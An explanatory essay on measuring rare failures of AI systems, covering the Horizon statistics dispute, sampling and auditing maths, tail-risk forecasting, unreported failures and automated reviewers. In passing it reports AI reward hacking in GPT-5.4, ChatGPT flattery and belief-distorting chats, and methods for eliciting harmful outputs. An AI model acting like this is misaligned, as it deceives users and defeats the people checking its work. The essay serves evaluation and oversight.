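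The claimants' barrister used an imaginary party to explain the problem of selection to Worden. If one person in 500,000 is called Penny Black, a party of 50 will probably not include one, unless the host has invited only people called Penny Black. Worden agreed that specific knowledge of this kind changes everything, but he denied that it applied to Horizon. He said the claimants had selected themselves years after their shortfalls, which could not have caused bugs to affect them earlier. Dawson answers with the example of two tossed coins. The chance that both show heads is 25%, and it rises to 50% when someone looks at the first and reports a head, although looking at a coin does not affect how it fell. A complaint can likewise be evidence of an earlier failure without having caused it.

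Fraser called Worden's method wholly flawed. He rejected its assumptions that the claimants were a random sample of subpostmasters and that bugs affected branches at random. One bug appears to have affected only outreach branches, a small part of the network, and went undiscovered for five years. Another affected only foreign currency transactions, so it could not affect a branch that handled none. The Post Office's barrister compared the risk of a bug to that of being struck by lightning. The claimants' expert, Coyne, replied that lightning would very rarely strike the same person five times, as he believed the outreach bug had done to one branch. An average over 3 million accounts was therefore based on the wrong reference class for many of the disputed branches.

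The calculation was also circular. Worden supported it with Horizon's good service record over 18 years, but the trial had to establish whether that record was good. Fraser found that Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, regularly recorded problems as user error unless someone ruled this out. If a company dismisses complaints because it believes its system is reliable, and then counts them as correct outcomes, it will measure a low error rate even if the system fails often. The insurer's figure of one in 10,000 could not be trusted if it came from counting only the complaints that the insurer had upheld.

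Fraser concluded that Horizon was not remotely robust until 2010 and that the robustness of its first online version was questionable. He accepted that the version introduced in 2017 was far more robust, but he still thought a court should decide a single case by looking at what happened in that branch in that period, weighing the evidence for and against a bug and the other possible causes, and applying the burden of proof. Millions of correct accounts elsewhere do not settle that case. He did not decide what had caused any individual claimant's losses. Their choice to bring claims could not establish the cause either, because some people complain when the software is right.

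He also said that he would have refused permission for expert statistical evidence if either side had asked. His reasons don't require going that far. They show that Worden calculated the wrong probability, but a frequency drawn from the right cases can be useful, and one came up at the trial. The Post Office altered branch accounts by issuing "transaction corrections", which subpostmasters could dispute. According to Coyne, 77% of the disputed corrections concerning the bank Santander were upheld. Worden thought this illustrated a process that worked well, but Fraser pointed out that nearly one in four of them should never have been issued. A subpostmaster who disputed one of these corrections therefore had about a 23% chance of being right before anyone examined the branch, even if the Post Office got nearly all its undisputed corrections right.

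### The presumption that computers work

Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which gives computer evidence an advantage before anyone calculates how likely an error was. If someone shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it has to prove that it worked. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in an Act of 1999.

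In principle, evidence can rebut this presumption that computers are reliable, but the person who has to rebut it often cannot get that evidence. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an article by a member of the House of Lords, states that the presumption applies in civil as well as criminal cases and that rebutting it usually requires access to the system. Subpostmasters had no such access and could only point to their shortfalls. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* identifies high costs, reluctance to disclose documents, and a lack of technical knowledge, including among judges, as further obstacles.

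The presumption fits AI systems even less well. The claims assistant fails about once in 10,000 interactions even when it is working normally, so a court could correctly presume that it was working normally when it refused the burst-pipe claim and still learn almost nothing about whether the refusal was right. Probable Futures, a group of academics, argued in a submission to the government that prosecutors should have to acknowledge the errors of probabilistic technology as important evidence in a defendant's favour. They also wanted prosecutors and developers to bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable.

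Reform has been slow. Members of the House of Lords tried to change the presumption through the Data Bill, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The ministry proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. It accepted submissions until April 2025, and in September 2026 it was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The presumption appears to remain in force.

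The Ministry of Justice's announcement of the review, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, warns that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. It also blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. No presumption can stop a party from misleading a court, but a rule requiring the Post Office to prove its software reliable would at least have given it a reason to look for the bugs.

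### Starting from the error rate

The insurer can fairly use its failure rate as a starting point. If 10 of every 11 complaints are unjustified, it need not pay everyone who complains, and it can ask for more evidence before reversing a refusal. The odds are then 10 to 1 against a failure, so a failure becomes the more probable explanation only if the evidence is more than ten times as likely after a failure as after a correct outcome. A copy of the current policy that covers burst pipes easily meets that standard, if no one disputes the facts of the damage.

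Once the insurer has used the rate to set those odds, citing it again to dismiss the policy or the record would count the same evidence twice. Nor is an unopened file a fair reason to rely on the rate, because the insurer, not the claimant, controls the records. At six minutes each, reading all 1,100 complaints would take 110 hours a day, the work of about 13 of its 60 readers. If people complained about correct outcomes once in 1,000 interactions instead, the insurer would need about twice as many readers as it has. It might then have to read the most promising complaints first, using the failure rates for different kinds of claim to choose them.

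## How many interactions must be examined to find rare failures

The calculations about the burst-pipe claim assumed that the insurer knew its failure rate. Its staff have to measure that rate by reading cases. When only one case in 10,000 is a failure, they need about a week to be fairly sure of finding one, and more than half a year to measure how often failures happen, by which time the assistant may have changed.

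### Finding one failure

If the failure rate is p, a randomly chosen case is correct with probability 1 − p, and n such cases are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure among them is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to c, the chance of success that the insurer wants, and solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If one in 10,000 cases is a failure, the staff must read 29,956 cases, or six days' worth, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single day's 5,000 cases have a 39% chance of containing a failure, so on most days the staff read for 500 hours and find none.

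A sample without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were above about 3/n, fewer than 5% of samples of n cases would contain no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05. After 5,000 cases with no failures, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below six in 10,000. The assistant could still be producing almost 6,000 failures a day, six times the actual number.

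An auditor could turn the rule into a test by reading 30,000 random cases and passing the assistant only if all of them are correct. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 interactions would pass about 5% of the time, which is reasonable if that rate is the limit. But an assistant that fails half as often would pass only 22% of the time, and one that fails a tenth as often would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, the insurer needs an assistant that fails far less often than the limit allows, or an auditor who reads more cases and tolerates a few failures.

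The number of interactions a day does not appear in these formulas. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, 30,000 cases are as informative about an assistant with a billion interactions a day as about one with 10 million. The sample needed grows as the failure rate falls, so a system becomes harder to audit as it becomes more reliable. If engineers cut the failure rate to one in a million, the staff would need to examine about 3 million cases, which would take 600 days, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

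### Measuring the rate

A sample of n cases contains np failures on average, but chance makes the actual number vary by roughly the square root of np. For 95% confidence that the estimated rate is within a share r of the true one, the insurer needs:

n = (1.96 / r)² × (1 − p) / p

To estimate the failure rate to within 20%, the staff must read about 960,000 cases, which takes 192 days. They would find about 96 failures, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures they find. To halve the margin of error, they would need to find four times as many failures, which means reading four times as many cases.

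| Aim, at a rate of one in 10,000 | Cases to read | Days of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of seeing a failure | about 6,900 | 1.4 |
| 95% chance of seeing a failure | about 30,000 | 6 |
| 99% chance of seeing a failure | about 46,000 | 9 |
| Rate to within 50% of its value | about 154,000 | 31 |
| Rate to within 20% of its value | about 960,000 | 192 |
| Rate to within 10% of its value | about 3.8 million | 768 |

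Comparing two versions of the assistant also takes a lot of reading. If a new version fails half as often as the old one, the staff would have to read about 470,000 cases from each version to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement with an ordinary 5% significance test. All these figures also assume that readers recognise every failure they read.

### Reading more of the risky cases

The staff can find more failures in the same time by reading the kinds of cases where failures are more common. Suppose claims under policies whose wording changed last year make up 1% of interactions, and the assistant gets one in 1,000 of them wrong. If the staff read 5,000 random cases a day, they see about 50 of these claims and find a failure among them once every 20 days on average. If they read 5,000 of these claims a day instead, they find about five failures a day.

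In stratified sampling, the insurer divides its interactions into groups, or strata, and decides how many cases to read from each. Suppose the staff spend 22 days taking half of their cases from the reworded policies and half from everything else. They read 55,000 cases from each group and find, on average, 55 failures in the first and five in the second. Dividing 60 failures by 110,000 cases would give a failure rate of about one in 1,800 interactions, more than five times the true rate.

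Reweighting removes this bias by weighting each case by its group's share of all interactions divided by the group's share of the sample. Cases under reworded policies get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the others get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted number of failures is 55 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98 = 11, and 11 in 110,000 is the true rate of one in 10,000.

The insurer has learned a lot about reworded policies, but its weighted estimate of the overall rate, though right on average, is less precise than one from 110,000 random cases. This is because nine-tenths of all failures occur outside that group, and the estimate depends mostly on the five found there. Stratification makes the overall estimate more precise when most failures occur in a small group. In the earlier example, mobile homes accounted for 0.2% of interactions and 600 of the 1,000 daily failures. By reading about 256 mobile-home cases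 a day instead of ten, the staff could estimate the overall rate to within 20% in 85 days instead of 192. The insurer would need a rough idea of each group's failure rate to choose how many mobile-home cases to read.

Risk-weighted sampling applies the same idea to individual cases. The insurer gives each case a risk score, reads high-scoring cases more often, and divides each case's weight by how much more often it was likely to be read. The danger is a failure with a very low score, because if the staff read such cases at a thousandth of the normal frequency, a single failure among them counts as 1,000. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, point out that a tester can limit the weights by mixing some ordinary random sampling into any targeted scheme. If the staff choose a tenth of their readings purely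 at random, no case can count for more than ten.

Reweighting works only if the insurer knows how likely it was to select each case. It does not know how likely a wronged claimant is to complain, so it cannot estimate the failure rate from the complaints it receives. Test prompts that developers choose for their difficulty have the same problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting whether types of forbidden content would become more or less common in a new OpenAI model. Among types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions based on prompts that had caused earlier models to fail got the direction right 54% of the time, which is close to chance, while predictions based on randomly selected ordinary conversations got it right 92% of the time.

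### When failures share a cause

If the assistant's files contain an outdated policy text, it may wrongly refuse every claim the text applies to, so failures come in clusters. The formulas still hold if the staff pick cases at random from the whole day and want only that day's failure rate. Clustering does affect them when the staff read similar cases together or draw conclusions about other days.

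Suppose auditors save time by reading claims in batches of 50 about the same type of policy. If one refusal in a batch is wrong because of an outdated text, many of the others probably are too, so reading them adds little information. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same batch. With m = 50 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so reading 5,000 claims gives about as much information as reading 850 chosen at random.

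Clustering in time is harder to notice. Suppose the assistant makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth a faulty update causes 10,000 failures. The average is still 1,000 a day, and the formula still gives a 95% chance of finding a failure in six days. But if faulty updates occur at random, there is a 53% chance that none of the six days has one, and the real chance of finding a failure is about 47%. If the staff spread the same 30,000 cases over 30 days, reading 1,000 a day, the chance would rise to about 86%.

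Clusters of failures are common enough that an auditor should expect them. The Horizon bugs that affected only outreach branches or foreign currency were one example. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in an AI system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories such as housing and substance use.

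When failures are clustered, finding one by chance can lead the insurer to the others. If staff trace a failure to an outdated text, they can search for every other claim in which the assistant used that text. This search can uncover thousands of failures that random sampling would have taken years to find one by one.

### When the assistant changes

A sample describes the version of the system that produced it. ChatGPT and related products had 29 releases and updates in about a year. At that pace, about 15 would occur in the 192 days the insurer needs to measure its failure rate. Not all of them would change the model's behaviour, but the insurer would often average over several versions, some of which it no longer used.

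Old inputs stay useful longer than old outputs because the insurer can run them through a new version of the system. After 192 days, it has 960,000 claims for which its staff have established the right outcome. Running them all through a new version costs about $960 in model fees, at the earlier price of a tenth of a cent per claim. The staff then need to read only the claims where the new version's outcome differs from the established one.

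Williams and colleagues used old inputs in a similar way, but without settled answers. They took random ChatGPT conversations with one deployed model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had started using the method before releases. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

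The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model does what training rewarded instead of what its developers intended. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behave differently. If they had reproduced the environment perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An insurer that reruns old claims would likewise have to restore the policy texts and databases as they were at the time.

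The simulation did better than a forecast of no change in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in eight of those. So an old sample may still be a good guide after a minor update, but the insurer cannot know that an update is minor until it has checked. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of that drift.

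### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

An auditor reading cases over many days will want to stop once the answer is clear, but ordinary significance tests do not allow this. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the auditor fixes the number of cases in advance and looks at the result once. If she looks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, she raises a false alarm about 19% of the time. If she keeps looking indefinitely, she is certain to raise one eventually.

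A test is anytime-valid if its error rate holds no matter when the auditor stops. The auditor can construct such a test by treating the audit as a series of bets. She starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the assistant fails at most once in 10,000 interactions. Suppose she suspects the real rate is one in 1,000. After each case, she multiplies her money by the probability of the result at the rate she suspects, divided by its probability at the claimed limit. A failure multiplies her money by 0.001/0.0001 = 10, and a correct outcome multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991.

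If the assistant fails exactly once in 10,000 interactions, these multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair. If it fails less often, she loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into 1/α dollars in such a game is at most α. If she rejects the insurer's claim only when she reaches $20, she will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, however often she checks. Two failures in the first 1,700 cases would be enough to reach $20.

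Showing that the assistant fails more often than the limit allows can be much quicker than showing that it meets the limit. If it fails once in 1,000 interactions, she needs about 3,000 cases on average, less than a day's reading. If it fails once in 20,000, half as often as the limit allows, and she bets on that rate, each correct outcome raises her money by only 0.005% and each failure halves it. She then needs about 195,000 cases on average, or 39 days, to confirm that the assistant meets the limit.

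Zhou and colleagues extend this method to auditors who choose what to read next based on what they have found. The auditor tests the claim that no group comprising at least a certain share of cases performs below a threshold. If the claim is true, every bet against such a group breaks even or loses money on average, so she can switch groups freely without raising the risk of a false alarm. She can also test the opposite claim, that her own search will find a failing group, but only after using up a budget of cases fixed in advance, because no valid test can do better than chance before then.

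One test used a simulated AI system that answered GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and had been made worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness lay could expose it by examining as few as 15 to 25 answers. An automated auditor that had to learn where to look needed more answers, but it found the weakness far more often than auditors following a fixed plan, who frequently passed the faulty system. How much a pass shows therefore depends on how well the auditor searched. With the clinical notes, the automated auditor also learned to concentrate on the categories with the lowest accuracy.

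The insurer will probably need more than 20 cases. Those experiments looked for groups that made up at least 5% of cases and failed often, and the auditor of the clinical notes tested whether accuracy was below 83%. The reworded policies make up only 1% of the insurer's interactions, and the assistant gets 99.9% of them right. The betting method still works at these low rates, but it cannot find failures in interactions the auditor has not read.

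### Forecasting beyond the sample

Some failures are so harmful that the insurer would want to know about them before the first one happens. For example, the assistant might reveal one customer's medical history to another. If this happens once in 100 million interactions, it will happen about every ten days, but the staff would have to read interactions for roughly 38 years to have a 50% chance of seeing one case.

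A forecast needs some sign of danger in outputs that are still harmless. Language models provide one because their outputs vary, so a model that refuses a request may comply if someone asks again. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. Over 10,000 tries per request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

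Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. A result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is roughly a straight line:

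ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. This means that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Multiplying n by ten has then cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then elicit the behavior about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000.

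Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but if the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, which would make some of them practically worthless.

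The direction of the errors also matters, because a developer who gets too low a forecast may release a dangerous model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated answers repeatedly and searched them for keywords. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half just 75% of the time.

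Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to estimate how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk, because in summer many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, and readings from above it would not reveal the drop. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and drew both the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt. Each forecast also used only ten scores, so it depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

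### Making rare outputs more common

Measuring elicitation probabilities can take thousands of attempts per query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as computationally infeasible for estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, so several groups have looked for ways to get more information from each attempt.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which corrects for biased selection as the insurer's weights do. They alter a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often, then generate answers from the copy. Each harmful answer x counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the copy. If the copy is 200 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/200 of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and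 the average over all the copy's answers is an unbiased estimate of the original's failure probability. The estimate will miss some failures unless the copy can produce every answer the original can. Mixing the two models' probabilities ensures this, much as random readings protect the insurer from extreme weights.

This method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because the ordinary estimates used 10,000 answers, too few to measure very low probabilities reliably. The method requires a reliable judge of which answers are harmful and access to the model's weights, which outside auditors seldom have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small models that answer a single message without reasoning first.

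Angell and colleagues also used the method to show how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% in the worst rewording. An auditor who tests each request in only one wording could therefore miss most of the risk. But after estimating the probabilities for 30% of the rewritten requests, they could predict fairly accurately how likely the highest probability among the rest was to exceed a given level.

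Pernice and Aranguri, researchers at MIT and the AI company Goodfire, also use a less safe version of the model, but blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, using blends that comply often, then extrapolate to the original. The trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale when compliance is below 50%. They observed this pattern but have no theory that guarantees it for other models.

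On one small model, Qwen 3 4B, the method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and did better than importance sampling. But the test measured only how well the method ranked requests. None of the requests had produced compliance in 100 attempts, and the method had to distinguish those that would produce some in 100,000 from those that would not. It could do this perfectly even if every estimated probability were ten times too low. Such an error would matter to an insurer predicting the number of failures a day, though it might not matter to one deciding which requests to fix first.

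*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a way to score probability estimates that accounts for the fact that estimates that are too low hide real failures, while those that are too high waste auditors' time. Its estimation method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion failure could consist of nine steps, each of which happens one time in ten after the one before it. A tester can estimate the probability of each step with a modest sample and multiply the results.

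In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They interrupt the model mid-answer and give more of the sampling budget to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety tasks, with both small and large models.

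All of these methods suit a company that can run its model thousands of times on the same input. The insurer could use them to find out how often the assistant would refuse the burst-pipe claim if given it repeatedly. To get the failure rate for a whole day, the insurer would also need a representative sample of claims.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

The methods so far require someone to specify the failure in advance, or at least to recognise it on reading. The insurer may also want to know how likely the next interaction is to fail in a way that nobody has yet seen. The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses the same problem for animal species. It estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a new species as the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

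Suppose the staff have read 960,000 cases and found 96 failures, 12 of which were each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next interaction fails in a new way is 12/960,000, or one in 80,000. At 10 million interactions a day, that is about 125 failures a day that are not of any kind on the insurer's list.

Li and colleagues turn this estimate into an anytime-valid upper limit, so developers can check it after every test and stop when it is low enough. The method imagines a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level. The gambler gains a little from every case without a new kind and loses heavily when one appears. New kinds of failure are common early in testing, so the gambler splits the money among bets that start at different times. The argument relies on the chance of a new kind only falling as the list of known failures grows, which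 holds if the system and its tasks stay the same.

The method was tested on about 5,000 sessions of real users working with AI coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. With accurate labels, it took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When an imperfect automatic labeller did most of the checking, 896 accurate labels were enough, but testing took 8,943 sessions.

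A limit of 10% would be useless to the insurer, whose assistant fails in only 0.01% of interactions. To lower the limit to 0.01% with 95% confidence, the basic method needs at least 30,000 cases, the same number as the rule of three, even if none of them shows a new kind of failure. The number needed also depends on how the insurer defines a kind of failure. It will finish much sooner if it counts all outdated policy texts as one kind than if it counts each text separately.

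The limit applies to how often new kinds of failure occur, not how much harm they do, so one wrongly refused claim counts the same as one leaked medical history. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to show up in any sample could do unlimited damage.

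## Unreported failures and automated review of every interaction

The insurer can read random cases and eventually learn how often its assistant fails, but it finds only one failure every two days this way. To find more of the 1,000 failures that occur each day, it can wait for people to report them or have another AI system read every interaction.

### Failures that nobody reports

The complaint figures so far rest on a guess that one in ten wronged people complain. Evidence from chatbots suggests this guess is reasonable. Potts and Sudhof took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, label each one. It labelled 62,557 as failures. The user gave an overt sign of trouble, such as a complaint or a correction, in 12% of these failures and no overt sign in 79%. The other 9% were mixed.

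Some of the silent users probably knew that something had gone wrong. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, the user abruptly leaves, and an operator might hear from more of these people if complaining were easier. Another common pattern is the confidence trap, in which the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user believes it. A better complaint form would not help there, because a claimant who believes the assistant's wrong answer that her policy excludes burst pipes sees nothing to report. Overt signs of failure were most over-represented in software development, where many users are experts who can spot a mistake, so a lack of complaints in other fields may only mean that users cannot check the answers.

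Potts and Sudhof gave four newer models 2,000 prompts from conversations in which the user had sent only one message. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. But no user replied to the new answers, so that last finding is weak evidence about whether people would have objected. The invisible share in the original data has a similar weakness, because 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Both researchers are also affiliated with a company, Bigspin AI, and promote their categories of failure as a tool for monitoring AI products, so an independent replication would be useful.

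User ratings can mislead an operator who is looking for failures. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined conversations with the chatbot Claude that a model had flagged for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users who left feedback gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. An operator who checked only badly rated conversations would tend to miss conversations like these.

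### Combining reports into evidence of a pattern

The reports that do arrive can be more useful together than separately. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme in which people affected by a particular system report specific experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in them trigger action. They knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI systems.

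Two American databases show why it matters to analyse reports together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank and requires a response, but does not itself analyse the complaints. Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had come from looking at the complaints as a whole, although academics have found worrying trends in them. By contrast, the officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the combined reports helped show that the raised risk was limited to younger men.

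Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out when a group's share of the reports is evidence that the system harms it more. By Bayes' rule:

group's risk / average risk = (group's share of reports / group's share of users) / (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

The administrator can calculate the first ratio on the right but usually has to assume a limit for the second. For example, if a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

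The insurer could discover the assistant's high failure rate for mobile homes this way. At the complaint rates assumed earlier, about 62 of each day's 1,100 complaints would come from mobile-home owners. That is 5.6% of complaints, or 28 times their 0.2% share of interactions. A greater readiness to complain could hardly explain this, because mobile-home owners would have to file 28 times as many complaints per failure as the average customer. A single day's complaints would therefore reveal a pattern that would take weeks to find by reading interactions at random. The ratio is still far below mobile-home owners' true risk, which is 300 times the average, because customers of all kinds also file unjustified complaints.

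Dai, Gradu and colleagues also designed the test so that an administrator can check it after every report, much like the betting method for audits. On real vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the test identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had originally revealed them.

The method requires knowing who the users are, because a large share of reports from one group means nothing unless we know that group's share of users. It also requires that enough people report problems and that false reports don't swamp the real ones. Someone then has to act on the results. A company that collects reports about its own product can ignore or hide what it finds, and outside groups often run out of money.

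Without a formal reporting scheme, how a company responds to failures depends on which ones attract attention. In April 2025, so many people posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery on Twitter that OpenAI withdrew the update responsible about a week after releasing it. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Dai, Raji and colleagues, writing in June 2025, had seen no comparable response from OpenAI. They suspect that the long personal stories on Reddit showed less clearly than the Twitter posts how widespread the problem was, but they acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to address because OpenAI could not fix the problem by reversing one update.

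### Reading everything automatically

An automated reviewer is a model or classifier that reads interactions and flags those that look like failures, whether or not anyone has noticed or complained. If it cost about as much per claim as the assistant, the insurer could review all 10 million interactions for roughly another $10,000 a day. The reviewer's usefulness depends on its sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct outcomes it flags).

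Suppose the insurer's reviewer has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It flags 950 of the day's 1,000 failures, but also about 50,000 of the 9,999,000 correct outcomes. The staff receive about 51,000 flags a day, and Bayes' rule, applied to flags as it was to complaints, shows that under 2% of them mark real failures.

The flags are still very useful. If the staff read 5,000 random flags a day, they find about 93 failures, compared with one every two days from reading random interactions. This assumes they recognise every failure they read, but people often miss failures when checking long runs of false alarms. Even if they recognise every one, 857 real failures remain among the unread flags, and the automated reviewer doesn't flag another 50.

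A lower false-alarm rate would help much more than a higher sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Share real | Failures found in 5,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | about 51,000 | 1.9% | 93 |
| 100% | 0.5% | about 51,000 | 2.0% | 98 |
| 50% | 0.05% | about 5,500 | 9% | 455 |
| 95% | 0.05% | about 5,950 | 16% | 798 |

The insurer would do better with the reviewer in the third row, which misses half of all failures, than with one that misses none but raises ten times as many false alarms. This holds only while the insurer has too few staff to read every flag. It does not hold for failures so harmful that the insurer must catch every one, such as leaked medical histories.

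A second reviewer that checks only the first one's flags could reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would leave about 1,150 flags, 78% of them real, which the staff could read in a morning. But two reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent. If one model wrongly flags an unusual but valid claim, another may well flag it too, and running the same model twice might remove almost none of the false alarms.

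OpenAI has an automated reviewer read nearly all the work of its internal coding agents and sends the more serious flags to people.

### Correcting the count of flags

The insurer might also hope to use the reviewer to estimate its failure rate, which would otherwise take 192 days of reading. The flag rate itself is no use for this, because about 0.51% of interactions get a flag and only 0.01% are failures. If the insurer knows the reviewer's error rates, however, it can work backwards. With θ for the failure rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, the flags consist of real failures and false alarms:

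flag rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

θ = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language models that grade other models' answers, with s and f estimated from cases whose true labels are known. In the insurer's case, the flag rate is 0.50945%, so the formula gives 0.00945% / 94.5% = 0.01%, the true rate of one in 10,000.

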